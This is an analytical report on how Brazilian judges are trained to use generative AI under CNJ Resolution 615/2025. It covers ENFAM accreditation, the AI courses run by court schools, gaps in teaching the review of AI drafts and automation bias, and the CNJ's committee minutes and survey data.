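# AI training for Brazilian judges: ENFAM, the court schools and the National Council of Justice

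## Who trains Brazilian judges and what the AI rules require

Public schools, most of them attached to courts, train new judges in Brazil and keep sitting judges up to date. In 2025 these schools also took on AI training. The National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ) lets judges use generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code) to help draft decisions, provided that a judge reviews the output and takes responsibility for it. The council relies partly on training to ensure that judges review the output properly. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), usually cited as Resolution 615/2025, sets out the duties.

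### The council and the schools

The CNJ has fifteen members with fixed terms, who supervise the courts' administration and finances and whether judges fulfil their official duties, according to Ferreira's (2024) dissertation at the University of Brasília. Brazil's Supreme Court has recognised the council's resolutions as primary norms with the force of law, so Resolution 615/2025 is binding.

Two national schools regulate the training of judges. The Superior Court of Justice set up ENFAM, the national school for training and developing magistrates. ENFAM's main function is to regulate the official courses for entry to the career and promotion, according to its *Plano de Desenvolvimento Institucional* (2025). That power comes from article 105 of the Constitution. Article 111-A gives a separate school, Enamat, the same power over labour judges, as the CNJ (2012) noted in a resolution on training.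 ENFAM's rules on courses and hours therefore do not apply to labour judges, although Resolution 615/2025 covers every branch of the judiciary.

Court schools, such as EMERJ in Rio de Janeiro and ESMAT in Tocantins, do much of the teaching. They belong to a state or federal court or are recognized under state law as official schools. Judges' associations also run schools, and some of these schools give official courses when a court delegates the work.

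Enaju, the National School of the Judiciary, trains court staff. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 643, de 22 de setembro de 2025* (2025) created it out of an older staff training centre. Under the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 257, de 11 de junho de 2026* (2026), Enaju accredits courses through its own system and heads a network that includes all the court schools. Judges fall under a different national school, ENFAM, which admits staff to accredited judges' courses only by exception. This split matters for AI because assistants help prepare the texts that judges sign, so an assistant and a judge working on the same draft fall under different schools.

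### Accreditation and what it is worth to a judge

Through accreditation, ENFAM recognises a course as official. According to ENFAM's short guide for schools, *Credenciamento de cursos oficiais* (2021), accreditation is meant to keep teaching uniform across the country. The current rules date from 19 August 2026, when ENFAM (2026) issued Resolution 28 and revoked the January 2025 version.

A school applies online for approval at least 30 days before a continuing course starts, or 60 days before an initial one. ENFAM's technical team gives an opinion and its secretary-general decides. Approval lasts two years. A continuing course needs at least 12 class hours, led by a teacher or tutor, and has to develop skills that judges use in their work. Seminars, congresses and lectures that only inform do not qualify.

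Course plans must meet separate requirements. In its Instrução Normativa 2 of January 2025, ENFAM (2025) tells schools to identify the performance problem that the course addresses and to write its specific objectives as observable conduct in a judge's work. At least 40% of the hours must go to active methods, such as working through a case. Classes may have up to 50 people in person, or 40 per tutor online, and a certificate requires at least 75% attendance or, online, 75% of the required performance. ENFAM's 2026 resolution revokes the resolution on which this instruction was based but does not expressly revoke the instruction itself. EMERJ's *Realizar cursos de formação continuada para magistrados*, an internal procedure, lists the instruction among the rules that the Rio school follows. The requirement for observable objectives suits AI training rather well, since it calls for an objective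 such as "finds the false citation in a machine-written draft" rather than "understands artificial intelligence."

The 12-hour minimum, down from 20, is a concession to busy judges. When ENFAM (2025) visited Paraná's court school, the school reported that the cut had raised judges' engagement and improved completion rates. This is the school's own account, and it doesn't show whether judges learned more. ENFAM requires schools to assess learning as well as satisfaction, but it receives the reports only when it asks for them. Its rules don't require schools to check how judges work some months after the course.

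Training requirements depend on a judge's career stage. New judges take a compulsory initial course of at least 480 hours over up to four months, including a national module of at least 40 hours taught by ENFAM. They must then complete at least another 120 hours during the two-year probation before tenure. Judges seeking promotion earn points for training. Under the scale that ENFAM (2026) adopted in its Resolution 30, also of 19 August, every 12 hours of accredited courses completed in the 24 months before the promotion notice earn 5 points, up to 25. Other relevant courses earn 2 points per 12 hours, up to 10. A judge can reach either maximum with five 12-hour courses.

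AI is a set part of training only in the initial course. ENFAM's minimum content for that course includes responsible AI in the national module, with topics such as human supervision, limits of use, bias and accountability. The local module, which the court schools teach, adds generative AI and its review. The eleven general themes for continuing courses do not include AI. Schools may still offer it, because ENFAM lists the ethical use of judicial innovation and applied technology among the aims of promotion courses and can accredit subjects outside the eleven themes. But an AI course earns the same points as a course on land registries, so a judge with ten years on the bench can collect the full 25 points without taking an AI course.

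### The training duties in Resolution 615/2025

Resolution 332, of 21 August 2020, was the CNJ's first set of rules on ethics, transparency and governance in the courts' production and use of AI. The council wrote it for the case-management and support tools of the time and later replaced it to cover generative AI, although an earlier draft by the CNJ (2024) would only have amended it.

The CNJ published the new resolution in its gazette on 14 March 2025, and it took effect 120 days later, in mid-July. Its main training provisions are spread across three chapters, and most of them bind institutions.

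Two provisions are statements of principle. Art. 2, X makes the continuing training of users in what AI systems are for, how they work and what risks they carry one of the foundations of AI use in the courts. Art. 3, VIII commits courts and their schools to offering judges and staff continuing training on the risks of automation, algorithmic bias and the critical analysis of AI results. Neither provision specifies what a course must contain or who has to attend.

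Art. 16, VII concerns the National AI Committee, which the resolution created to help the CNJ apply its rules. The committee monitors the training that courts offer and may "request or suggest" that ENFAM and Enamat develop curriculum standards and courses on AI. This wording gives it no power to impose a syllabus on either school. Both schools have a voting representative on the committee.

Under art. 19, §4, the committee must also write a good-practice manual in plain language and update it periodically. It must cover suitable and forbidden uses, recommended settings, how to read results critically and how to correct errors. The article sets no deadline for the manual and does not require judges to read it.

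The broadest institutional duty is in art. 19, §5, which requires courts and their schools to give judges and staff continuing training in generative AI, in line with guidelines from the CNJ, ENFAM and Enamat, and to keep them current as the technology changes. This applies whether the tool comes from the court or from a private account. When a court buys a tool, art. 20, III also requires the court and its schools to offer training on limits, risks and responsible use before people use the tool in their work. Because this second duty falls on "contracting" courts, the express requirement to train people beforehand does not clearly cover systems that a court builds itself, although art. 19, §5 still applies to them.

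Only art. 19, §3, I places a training duty on the user. A judge or staff member who signs up individually for an AI service and uses it at work must complete specific training on best practices, limitations, risks and ethical use, following a "standardised digital literacy programme". The article refers to art. 16, VII for that programme, but art. 16, VII only lets the committee ask the schools for curricula. The duty therefore depends on a programme that the resolution does not itself create. If no national programme exists, a subscriber can take whatever course the local school offers, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the duty.

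### The review that training is meant to support

Human review here means that the judge personally checks, corrects, and adopts or rejects what an AI system produced. Art. 19, §3, II allows generative AI only as an aid and forbids using it to decide cases autonomously, without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision and for the information in it. Art. 20, IV repeats the rule for tools under a court contract.

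Arts. 32 and 34 set design requirements for human review. Under art. 32, a system must let its internal users examine the generated content and the data behind it in detail, see the premises and method, and make corrections, and it may never displace their final authority. Art. 34 requires the courts' computer systems to demand human supervision and to let the competent judge change any AI product where appropriate. These rules ensure that a judge can review a draft, but they do not specify how closely the judge must review it. No article requires the judge, for example, to compare a summary with the case file or open each precedent that a draft cites.

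The resolution's annex classes tools that produce supporting text for judicial acts as low risk, provided the judge supervises the work and settles the final version. Tools that weigh evidence in contested cases or reach conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts are high risk, and art. 19, §3, V bars the use of private chatbots for these purposes. In practice, a judge can easily move from a permitted use to a prohibited one in the same chat window, by typing "tell me whether this claim succeeds" instead of "draft the reasoning for the outcome I have chosen". Judges need some knowledge of the annex to avoid this, which a course could teach. The parties to a case cannot easily check how the judge used AI, because art. 19, §6 lets the judge decide whether to mention it in the decision, though the court's internal system must log the use automatically.

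Art. 3, VIII refers to "riscos da automação", the risks of automation. The resolution names algorithmic bias, which is systematic unfairness or error in a system's output, and provides for audits and corrections when results are discriminatory. It does not name automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Algorithmic bias and automation bias can occur separately. A drafting tool shows algorithmic bias if it proposes lower damages for claimants from poor districts because past rulings did so. An auditor could detect this by running test cases without involving a judge. Automation bias can occur even when the tool is even-handed. If it cites a nonexistent precedent once in fifty drafts, a judge who found the previous forty-nine in order may sign that one without checking it. An audit of the software alone would not show how often this happens,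 so someone would have to study what judges do with the drafts. Better data may correct the skewed damages, but it does little to make judges check drafts, and a more accurate tool may even make checking feel less necessary.

The resolution comes closest to addressing automation bias in art. 10, I, which bans tools that create a user's "absolute dependence" on a proposed result with no possibility of changing or reviewing it. A tool that lets users edit its results passes that test even if nobody ever edits them. "Critical analysis" of results, in art. 3, VIII, could well include automation bias, which would give a school enough support to teach the subject. The resolution would also support a school that spent its hours on discriminatory data and writing good prompts.

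### Two judges before their first use

A judge who wants help with a judgment might use a personal chatbot subscription, while a colleague in another court might use an AI drafting tool that the court has bought for its judges.

| | Personal subscription | Tool bought by the court |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Open to the judge only if the court offers no AI tool specifically trained and customised for judicial work (art. 19, §2) | Access through the court is the preferred route (art. 19, §1) |
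| Training | The judge must complete it; the court and its school must provide it (art. 19, §3, I) | The court and its school must offer it before use (art. 20, III) |
| Oversight | The judge must report the use to the court (art. 19, §7) | The court must assess the tool's risk and enter it in Sinapses, the national catalogue (arts. 9 and 24) |
| Confidential material | Off limits unless anonymised at source or effectively protected by other means (art. 19, §3, IV) | The same rule applies (art. 20, V) |
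| Review | The judge must check the output and answers for the decision (art. 19, §3, II) | The same rule applies (art. 20, IV) |

A judge who uses a private AI contract at work must already have done the training. Art. 19, §3 does not use the word "before", but it lists training among the conditions for such use, and it would be strange if a judge could meet that condition a year later. A colleague without a private contract has no personal duty to train. Art. 20, III places the duty on the court, so once the court has offered a session, the colleague can skip it and use the tool without breaching that rule.

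The difference makes some sense, because a court that buys a tool has had the chance to vet the supplier, negotiate the handling of data and configure the product, whereas a subscriber does all of this alone. But the source of the tool offers no obvious protection against automation bias, and a court's endorsement could make a judge more trusting. A court could close the gap by requiring a certificate to log in, which the resolution neither requires nor forbids.

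### How binding the duties are

The CNJ used "must" in several of these articles but gave almost no criteria for judging whether a court or a judge had complied. It set no minimum hours, test or deadline for renewing the training, although the word "continuing" recurs. A two-hour demonstration the day before launch would arguably satisfy art. 20, III, but would be far too short for ENFAM to accredit. Elsewhere in the same text, the CNJ set exact deadlines. Courts had 12 months to adapt existing AI systems and must report adverse incidents within 72 hours.

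Enforcement is mild. Under art. 40, the committee monitors AI use that departs from the rules "sem caráter disciplinar" (without disciplinary character). It can call for an audit or refer a problem to the competent body, but someone else would have to bring any disciplinary case. The committee also monitors the training that courts offer, so a court could answer fully by listing its courses, even if nobody attended them. Training is not among the five items that art. 18 requires in the committee's annual public report, though the committee could cover it under one of them, an overview of AI use in the judiciary.

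The 2026 amendments did not change the training articles. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), the only known amendment as of December 2026, changes only art. 15, on the committee's membership. It raises the number of CNJ councillors on the committee from two to three and requires one of them to be the councillor responsible for personal data. A month later, the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026) gave the committee its internal rules. These restate its duties to write the manual and monitor training, keep the phrase "sem caráter disciplinar", and let it request documents from the courts through its president. They also add Enaju, the national school responsible for judges' assistants, to ENFAM and Enamat as schools that the committee may ask for curriculum standards.

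## What course programmes and timetables show

The CNJ left the content of AI training almost entirely to the schools, so the schools' published programmes are the best guide to what judges study. But programmes show only what the schools planned to teach, not who attended, what teachers said or what anyone learned. Teachers may also cover subjects that aren't on the timetable.

### ENFAM's courses and events

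In April and May 2025, a few weeks after the CNJ published Resolution 615/2025, ENFAM scheduled a 40-hour course on the judiciary and digital governance. ENFAM's timetable, *O Judiciário e a Governança Digital* (2025), allots 14 of those hours to AI. Leonardo Peter, the school's executive secretary, was scheduled to teach the regulation of AI for two hours. Caroline Tauk, the federal judge who coordinated the course, had two hours for risks, biases, discrimination and ethical principles in generative AI, the same amount of classroom time as blockchain and smart contracts. The other ten hours were for an online forum on the challenges of generative AI in the judiciary.

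The title of Tauk's session suggests that it was about algorithmic bias, since it puts "biases" next to "discrimination", though a class on risks could easily cover judges' over-trust in AI too. The timetable has no session on using a tool or checking a draft. That is reasonable for a course on digital governance, but it left the court schools to teach the practical side of human review.

ENFAM also advertised another body's course on internet governance in March 2026. Six days before the course began, ENFAM's secretary-general invited the Minas Gerais court school to nominate one person for the ten free places that the organisers had reserved for ENFAM's whole network (Presser, 2026, *Ofício-circular SGE-ENFAM/ENFAM n. 1/2026*). The classes covered internet law, data protection, children's online safety and election rules. None was devoted to AI, so the course provides little evidence of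 AI training.

A one-day event on 28 May 2026 came much closer to addressing the problem of human review. ENFAM gave one hour-long panel the subtitle "Fundamentação, Risco de Automação e Limites Cognitivos" (reasoning, automation risk and cognitive limits). A justice of the Superior Labour Court covered the danger that AI will standardise the reasoning in judgments, and a judge working with the CNJ covered the parts of judging that nobody can delegate to a machine. The panel's subtitle is the closest any of these timetables comes to naming automation bias.

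But the day consisted of talks, debates and research presentations, with no exercises. ENFAM does not accredit purely informative lectures, and it has good reason, because a judge can agree with a talk on over-trusting AI and still skim AI drafts. As of December 2026, there is no known timetable for a later ENFAM course on generative AI.

### Court-school courses from 2021 to 2026

EMERJ, the Rio de Janeiro school, has the longest run of published programmes, which show how the subject changed. EMERJ's *Inteligência Artificial e Novas Tecnologias* (2021) describes a 30-hour online course from the year before ChatGPT's release. The course's stated aim was to prepare judges to reflect on AI and to decide cases that involved it. The classes covered questions that litigants might bring to court, such as who owns the copyright in a machine-made work and whether a robot can have legal personality.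 One video covered ethical principles and "cognitive biases", and another covered algorithmic discrimination. For the final assessment, judges in groups of five orally answered a question about AI and the judiciary.

EMERJ's 20-hour course *Inteligência Artificial. Homo Digitalis* (2024), held in April, was still about disputes in cyberspace. By November, EMERJ's 40-hour course *Inteligência Artificial Generativa e sua Aplicação no Judiciário* (2024) was teaching judges to write with a chatbot. Its programme has fifteen specific objectives, most of them about ChatGPT. Judges would learn to calibrate it, give it personas, adapt its style to each case and use it to produce reasoned decisions. Only three objectives concern limits, ethical use and the reasons why AI cannot replace a judge.

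Of the fourteen half-hour videos in that course, one covered algorithmic bias and how to correct it. In its rationale, EMERJ also recommended using ChatGPT to review and correct texts that judges had written. Four months later, the CNJ required judges to review AI-generated text. The course assessment did not test either kind of review. A judge could earn all 100 points by joining live classes, posting in forums and adding to a shared board and a glossary.

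EMERJ then moved to training on the court's own drafting assistant, ASSIS. Its June 2025 programme, *ASSIS* (2025), lasts 12 hours, ENFAM's minimum for a continuing course. EMERJ also continued to offer general courses. *Desafios da Tecnologia na Justiça* (2026) covers digital life, AI in government, cybersecurity and deepfakes in 14 hours, without practice on any drafting tool.

In Paraná, the judges' school EMAP planned a 20-hour course for February and March 2026. According to its timetable, *Inteligência Artificial Generativa (IAG) no Poder Judiciário* (2026), the online part covers regulation, ethics and data protection and includes two recorded lessons by Tauk, who had coordinated ENFAM's 2025 course. Judges then meet in person for a day. The morning covers uses of AI other than drafting decisions, such as data analysis and office management. The afternoon covers Microsoft's Copilot,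 writing prompts, and building simple applications or agents.

TRT4, the labour court for Rio Grande do Sul, offered *Introdução à Inteligência Artificial para o Poder Judiciário* (2025), a ten-hour online course that each participant took alone. It was mostly about machine learning and the national Sinapses platform. Participants learned how to structure an AI project and saw systems that several courts had built. The syllabus does not mention generative AI or the review of drafts. The course derives from CNJ's course of the same name (2023), and both had a 70% pass mark.

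| Course | Hours | Places | Format | Main content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERJ, Sept.–Oct. 2021 | 30 | 40 | Online | Regulation, copyright, data protection | Forums and case questions 80 points, oral group answer 20 |
| EMERJ, Nov.–Dec. 2024 | 40 | 40 | Online | Legal writing with ChatGPT | Forums 45, live classes 30, shared board 20, glossary 5 |
| EMERJ, June–July 2025 | 12 | 28 | One day in person, then online | The court's tool, ASSIS | Participation 50, case study 35, quiz 15 |
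| TRT4, Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 10 | 150 | Self-taught online | Machine learning, Sinapses | Quizzes, with 70 of 100 points to pass |
| EMAP, Feb.–March 2026 | 20 | Not stated | Online, plus one day in person | Regulation, Copilot, prompts, agents | None stated |
| EMERJ, Aug.–Sept. 2026 | 14 | 40 | Online | Digital governance, cybersecurity, deepfakes | Live classes 30, forums 30, quiz 20, glossary 10, shared board 10 |

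The number of places gives some idea of a course's reach. A teacher can watch 28 judges use a tool, whereas TRT4 could offer 150 places because nobody had to teach in person. Staff and interns could also take those places, so the figure is not a count of judges. National totals are not counts of judges trained in AI either. *Boletim Técnico # 130* (2024) reported that CNJ's Justiça 4.0 programme had trained 3,259 people in the first half of 2024, but students and members of the public could enrol, and AI was only one of several subjects.

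### The ASSIS course, session by session

ASSIS drafts decisions, answers questions and can be customised. EMERJ offered the seventh round of the course to judges with civil caseloads. They were to attend from nine to six on 30 June 2025 and finish with four hours online over the following week.

The day started with an hour on the history of computing, from Alan Turing to big data, and the philosophy of technology. The next two hours covered AI and its regulation, including Resolution 615/2025 and a pending AI bill, as well as privacy, personal cybersecurity and the books of the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The judges would have learned all of this through lectures and discussion.

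In the third session, which also lasted two hours, the teachers explained the purpose, infrastructure and functions of ASSIS. They also covered the judge's responsibilities and the risks, which EMERJ lists as cognitive biases, opacity, transparency and "auto alimentação" (literally "self-feeding"). Judges then tried the tool under guidance.

The fourth session, a three-hour workshop with real cases, was the only one with human review on its syllabus. Judges were to draft decisions with ASSIS, discuss the quality and limits of the results, and adjust the tool to different kinds of case and decision. The last two topics were criteria for human review and a workflow for productivity. If the teachers divided the time equally among these five topics, the review criteria got 36 minutes. Judges may also have practised checking while they discussed the drafts, so the real figure could be higher,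 but not much more than three of the course's twelve hours.

The online part was mostly about prompt writing. Judges received slides on ethics, the history of AI and prompt engineering, along with prompt manuals from Google, Anthropic and IBM. No title on the reading list is specifically about checking AI output. The case study task was to write a prompt for a damages claim in a small-claims court, "com análise crítica" (with critical analysis).

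By main subject, the course spent roughly three hours on the technology and the tool, two on law and risks, three on supervised drafting with some review, and four on online work, where prompts took the largest share. These divisions are approximate because ethics and the judge's responsibility come up throughout.

The objectives are better than this division of time suggests. Two of the five are that judges should be able to examine ASSIS's results critically, identifying limitations or biases, and to judge how reliable its suggestions are. The previous year's ChatGPT course had no equivalent objectives. Both are close to the observable objectives that ENFAM asks schools to write, and they show that EMERJ regarded reviewing the output as a skill judges need to learn.

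The marks do not follow the objectives, though. Half the points are for participation. A judge who took part fully and answered the whole quiz correctly would have 65 points. EMERJ requires 75% for a certificate, so if the school applies that threshold to the points, the judge would need at least ten more from the prompt-writing case study. The programme's general notes call the final case study optional, which is hard to reconcile with its 35 points. The critical analysis might include the text that the prompt produced, in which case the exercise would test some checking, but a judge could also satisfy it by explaining why the prompt was a good one.

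### Automation bias and flawed drafts

None of the six programmes in the table contains the term "automation bias". The closest term is EMERJ's "cognitive biases". Automation bias is a cognitive bias, so the third ASSIS session may well have covered it. But EMERJ lists the phrase with opacity among the risks of the AI system, and a teacher could just as well have used it to mean prejudices that the system picks up from human texts. The 2026 EMERJ course includes confirmation bias in a class on deepfakes and echo chambers, where the concern is what citizens believe online.

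The programmes also do not include an exercise in which judges have to find known errors in a draft. The ASSIS workshop is a partial substitute, since judges see real output and discuss its faults, but chance determines which faults appear. ASSIS might produce a good draft, or it might misstate a date without the judge or the teacher noticing, and the class would then believe the draft was sound.

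A teacher could prepare a draft from a finished case and insert errors such as a precedent that doesn't exist, a wrong payment date and a summary that omits one of the defendant's arguments. The class would check the draft against the case file, and the teacher could then count the errors each judge missed. The count would give the school a measure of how well judges check drafts, and give the judges some idea of how much they miss. The exercise would take perhaps an hour and need no new technology.

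No programme includes an exercise in finding errors in a draft, so no mark in the table measures that skill directly. TRT4 set the clearest pass mark, an average of at least 70 points in quizzes that tested knowledge of machine learning and Sinapses. A labour judge could pass with full marks and count the course towards promotion without ever looking for an error in a draft. The forums, boards and glossaries in the EMERJ courses record that judges took part. They may prompt good discussion, but writing thoughtfully about AI's limits in a forum does not show that a judge can find a false citation.

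### From general courses to training on one tool

General courses and tool training prepare judges for different things. A general course teaches rules and concepts that stay useful when the court changes AI supplier. It also helps judges with cases about AI, such as a dispute over a deepfake. It cannot teach them where a particular system tends to fail, such as whether it overlooks documents in a long case file or treats the claimant's allegations as proven facts. Judges learn that by using the system on cases they know well.

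Training on one tool can offer that experience, and the ASSIS workshop was designed to do so. But its lessons become outdated as developers change the product, and some may not apply to the next one. Enthusiasm for the tool can also reduce caution. EMERJ justified the ASSIS course partly by the need to maximise the tool's benefits, shorten proceedings and reduce errors. These aims conflict in practice, because careful review takes up some of the time that drafting with AI saves. A course on productivity workflows ought to tell judges how much of the time saved they should expect to spend on review.

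The choice of teachers adds to the problem. Daniel de Lima Haab, who heads the Rio court's technology department, was listed as a teacher for three of the four classroom sessions and as tutor for the online part. He probably knows ASSIS's faults as well as anyone, but his department is responsible for the tool. In August 2025 he also assured the court's AI committee that the 12-hour course had proved effective. The minutes, TJRJ's *Ata de Reunião N. 01/2025* (2025), contain no figures to support this.

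At the same meeting, the committee unanimously refused a request from judges in the courts for children, young people and the elderly to use ASSIS without taking the course. By making the course a condition of access, Rio went further than Resolution 615/2025, which obliges courts only to offer the training. The court can easily apply this rule to ASSIS because it controls both the course and the login, but it could not do the same for a private chatbot account. The committee also planned shorter modules for judges' assistants.

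Three announcements from late 2026 show how varied the training had become. In September, Gullino (2026) reported in *Programa gratuito vai capacitar 5 mil profissionais da Justiça em IA* on a free programme in AI and cloud computing for 5,000 justice professionals, with practical training and certifications. It is unclear how many of the 5,000 are judges, or who runs and pays for the programme. The number of judges matters because cloud computing is more relevant to the people who run court systems than to judges. The sponsor matters because a technology company would have a commercial reason to teach its own products.

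The Alagoas school, Esmal, taught 40 judges the same month. The first day covered Resolution 615/2025 and drafting tools that the instructor, judge Mário de Medeiros, and colleagues had built, according to *Capacitação sobre IA Generativa no Poder Judiciário é realizada na Esmal*, an article by the school's press office in Aqui Acontece. For the second day, the instructors planned to cover Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and tools still in development. A participating judge praised the training for helping to raise productivity and reduce the backlog.

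The Alagoas course went further than ASSIS by teaching judges about tools that judges make. The resolution separates systems that a court provides from services that an individual subscribes to, and these tools do not fit neatly into either category. Building a drafting tool also requires the skill to test it on many cases before colleagues rely on it, and those colleagues may trust it more because a fellow judge made it. The press account mentions ethical, safe and responsible use as a pillar of the course but describes no exercise in testing tools or reviewing their drafts.

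In November, the Superior Court of Justice, which set up ENFAM, was planning to train its own justices in the use of AI, according to VEJA's *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (2026). Reviewing drafts carefully matters even more there than in a trial court, because judges across Brazil cite the court's decisions as precedent and an error that a justice overlooks can pass into many other judgments.

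## What official surveys and committee minutes show

AI courses for sitting judges differ from school to school, and no national body had set a common minimum for them when Resolution 615/2025 took effect. The National AI Committee began work on a common minimum in September 2025. Around the same time, the CNJ was collecting data on how courts use AI and whether they train people to use it.

### The attempt at a common curriculum

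The committee, chaired by CNJ councillor Daniela Madeira, began its work on 30 September 2025. According to the minutes, the CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025), the committee divided its work among five groups. The training group's tasks were digital literacy, a manual on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the design of course sequences. Ilan Presser of ENFAM was to coordinate the group and propose minimum course content within 15 days.

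The committee also decided to send the courts a questionnaire about the training they already offered and the difficulties they had with AI. It promised a minimum curriculum within three months. If the course proved viable, ENFAM and Enamat would sign cooperation agreements and replicate it.

Training was to start with judges and then extend to the courts' IT departments. Ana Claudia Torres Vianna, an appeal judge on the committee, argued that other staff needed it too, especially in the appeal courts, where AI tools work well only if a judge's team adopts them and knows how to use them. Judges' assistants work on the same drafts as the judges, which supports her argument. At its next meeting, the committee added the new national school for court staff to its plans.

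At that meeting, on 7 November, the committee discussed a syllabus for a course on generative AI in legal work and accepted a three-module structure, according to the CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025). The preliminary module would introduce the subject and raise awareness, the basic module would cover technical and legal knowledge, and the intermediate module would cover practical use, challenges and ethics. Members also wanted people to take a self-taught introduction to AI's risks and effects before any technical course.

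One proposal was to move ethics to the start of the course. Judges who stopped after the basic module would otherwise miss it, and those who continued might already have formed habits with a chatbot. But ethical problems are easier to teach with real drafts in front of the class, which is a reason to keep ethics alongside practical use. The minutes leave the question unresolved. The task list at the end still places ethics in the intermediate module, but also names it as one of the course's pillars.

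The outline does not specify class hours, assessment or who should attend. It mentions neither human review nor automation bias. Both could come under "challenges", and members did discuss the risk AI poses to judges' autonomy, but the outline is too short to show whether judges would practise finding errors in a draft.

### Guidance or obligation

The committee recorded its course as a "diretriz orientativa, não obrigatória" (a guideline, not an obligation), out of respect for the schools' teaching autonomy. Schools could adapt it to their circumstances if they stayed consistent with the suggested content.

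The resolution prescribes a "standardised digital literacy programme" for users of private AI contracts, but it is hard to see how the programme is standardised if every school can change it. The guideline does not strictly contradict the resolution, because it concerns what schools teach and those users must still complete some training.

The legal case for a guideline is strong, since the committee cannot impose a syllabus on ENFAM or Enamat. A guideline is also more practical because courts use different tools. Training on Rio's ASSIS would be of little use in Paraná, where the judges' school teaches Copilot. Products change quickly too, and a school can rewrite a class faster than a national committee can revise a syllabus.

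The case for a compulsory standard is strongest for judges' private subscriptions to AI tools, which is also the use for which the resolution requires one. ChatGPT works the same way in Acre as in São Paulo, so differences between courts do little to justify separate standards. A judge's tendency to trust a fluent draft doesn't depend on the court either. Without a common minimum, one judge might meet the duty with ten hours of quizzes on machine learning and another with an afternoon of supervised drafting, and the CNJ could not tell whether either was enough.

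A short compulsory core would meet most of these concerns. It could cover the forbidden uses of private chatbots and the handling of confidential documents, include an exercise in finding errors, and leave the rest to the schools. The preliminary module could have done this, but it would be binding only if the CNJ amended the resolution or the national schools agreed. The committee chose to give the resolution time before proposing amendments, and left it to Madeira's office to submit the agreements with ENFAM and Enamat to the CNJ's presidency.

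### What followed by December 2026

The committee met again on 5 December 2025 and discussed a survey of AI projects and the future of the Sinapses catalogue. The CNJ's minutes, *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), contain nothing about the curriculum or the agreements. Presser, who was to coordinate the training group, had sent apologies for this meeting and the one in November. The committee planned to discuss only Sinapses at its next meeting, on 12 December. The three months it had allowed for the curriculum ended at the end of December.

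As of December 2026, there is no known public record of a signed agreement with ENFAM or Enamat, an issued curriculum or a national good-practice manual. There are no known minutes from 2026 either. An agreement could exist in an administrative file that is not online. But the internal rules the CNJ gave the committee in April 2026 call for it to publish its minutes and approved documents, and a separate CNJ order makes the committee's president responsible for an annual activity report. Judges can use a manual only if they can find it, so the lack of any trace suggests the committee had not finished it.

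The Rio school, EMERJ, has published a manual on good practice in using AI, which Queiroz (2026) reported on 12 November in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. Under EMERJ's guidance, AI can take part in almost every stage of preparing a decision, from the first analysis of the case to revising the judgment. The manual also covers limits, responsibilities and risks. Judges elsewhere may find it useful, but it is one state school's advice, and the national committee still has to write its own manual.

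### The 2024 survey

The CNJ has surveyed the courts about AI since 2020, in partnership with the United Nations Development Programme. The 2024 edition, *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025), describes the year before Resolution 615/2025 and draws on replies from 92 of the 95 courts and judicial councils. About 79% of the people who filled in the form worked in IT, and about 4% were judges.

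The CNJ asked whether each body had offered its professionals training in generative AI during the year. Half said yes, 33.9% said no, 11.9% had offered it on an external learning platform and 4.2% described other situations. The CNJ presents these as shares of courts and councils, but they are almost certainly shares of replies. The 92 bodies sent 118 replies, because 15 of them answered more than once and one answered nine times, and the percentages exactly match 59, 40, 14 and 5 replies out of 118. The CNJ examined the repeated forms and contacted courts whose answers conflicted, but the 26 surplus replies could still shift the result by several percentage points.

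The question was also broad. Workshops counted, and "professionals" could mean anyone at the court, so a court that ran a single workshop for its programmers could truthfully answer yes even if none of its judges had been trained.

The best-known figure from this survey is that people used personal email accounts to access generative AI in 57.6% of cases. In its conclusion, the CNJ treats this as the share of courts using generative AI whose professionals work this way, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. Only 54 replies reported using generative AI, while the percentages for the different kinds of account fit a total of 92 answers, so respondents probably ticked more than one option. The options for personal accounts also mention staff and contractors but not judges. The figure shows that private accounts were common in the courts in 2024, but not how many judges had one.

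### The schools' diagnosis and the mapping of November 2025

On 7 November 2025, the committee viewed a Power BI dashboard with the results of the questionnaire on existing training at the judges' schools. The CNJ minutes contain no figures and there is no known published report, so it is unclear how many schools replied, how long their courses were or how many judges had taken one. Of everything the CNJ collected in these months, these results would have been the most useful for assessing the training.

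To map AI projects, the CNJ had courts fill in one form about the institution and another about each project. The CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) gives the institutional results, from 51 of the 57 state, federal and labour courts, which replied between 6 and 18 November. IT staff again filled in most of the forms. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* gives the project results, which cover 157 projects in 43 courts.

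Courts stated on the project form whether they had offered training to users. They reported full training for 56 projects, partial or initial training for 39, training in preparation for 9 and none for 15. The question did not apply to the other 38, which were not yet in production. Excluding those, courts had offered at least some training for 95 of 119 projects, or 80%, and full training for 47%.

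These numbers are encouraging, but they cover different kinds of systems. Fifty-six projects generate text such as draft orders and judgments, while others sort petitions or read scanned documents. The CNJ did not publish separate training figures for drafting tools, where human review matters most. It also did not define "full" training, so a court could have applied the term to a 12-hour course or a video.

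The duty to offer training before first use applies to tools that a court contracts, and few of the systems reported on the project form clearly fall under it. Courts developed 99 of the projects in-house without outside partners, and only 9 came from contracts for products on the market.

### Personal accounts and missing logs

According to the CNJ minutes of 5 December, the mapping showed that 20% use personal accounts and 28% have no automatic record of AI use in judicial decisions. These figures make the need for training look urgent, but neither matches the published report.

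In the CNJ report, 12 of the 51 courts (23.5%) gave personal accounts as their licensing model, half of them free and half paid. Judges in the other 39 courts may well have private subscriptions too. The 23.5% does not show a fall from the previous year's 57.6%, which appears to count ticked options rather than courts.

The minutes' figure of 28% for courts without automatic logs is probably a mistake. In the report, 16 of the 57 courts surveyed (28%) do log generative AI use in decisions automatically, and 13 (23%) keep no specific record. The 23% matches the minutes, which seem to use all 57 courts as the base for both percentages and to list the courts with automatic logs as lacking them.

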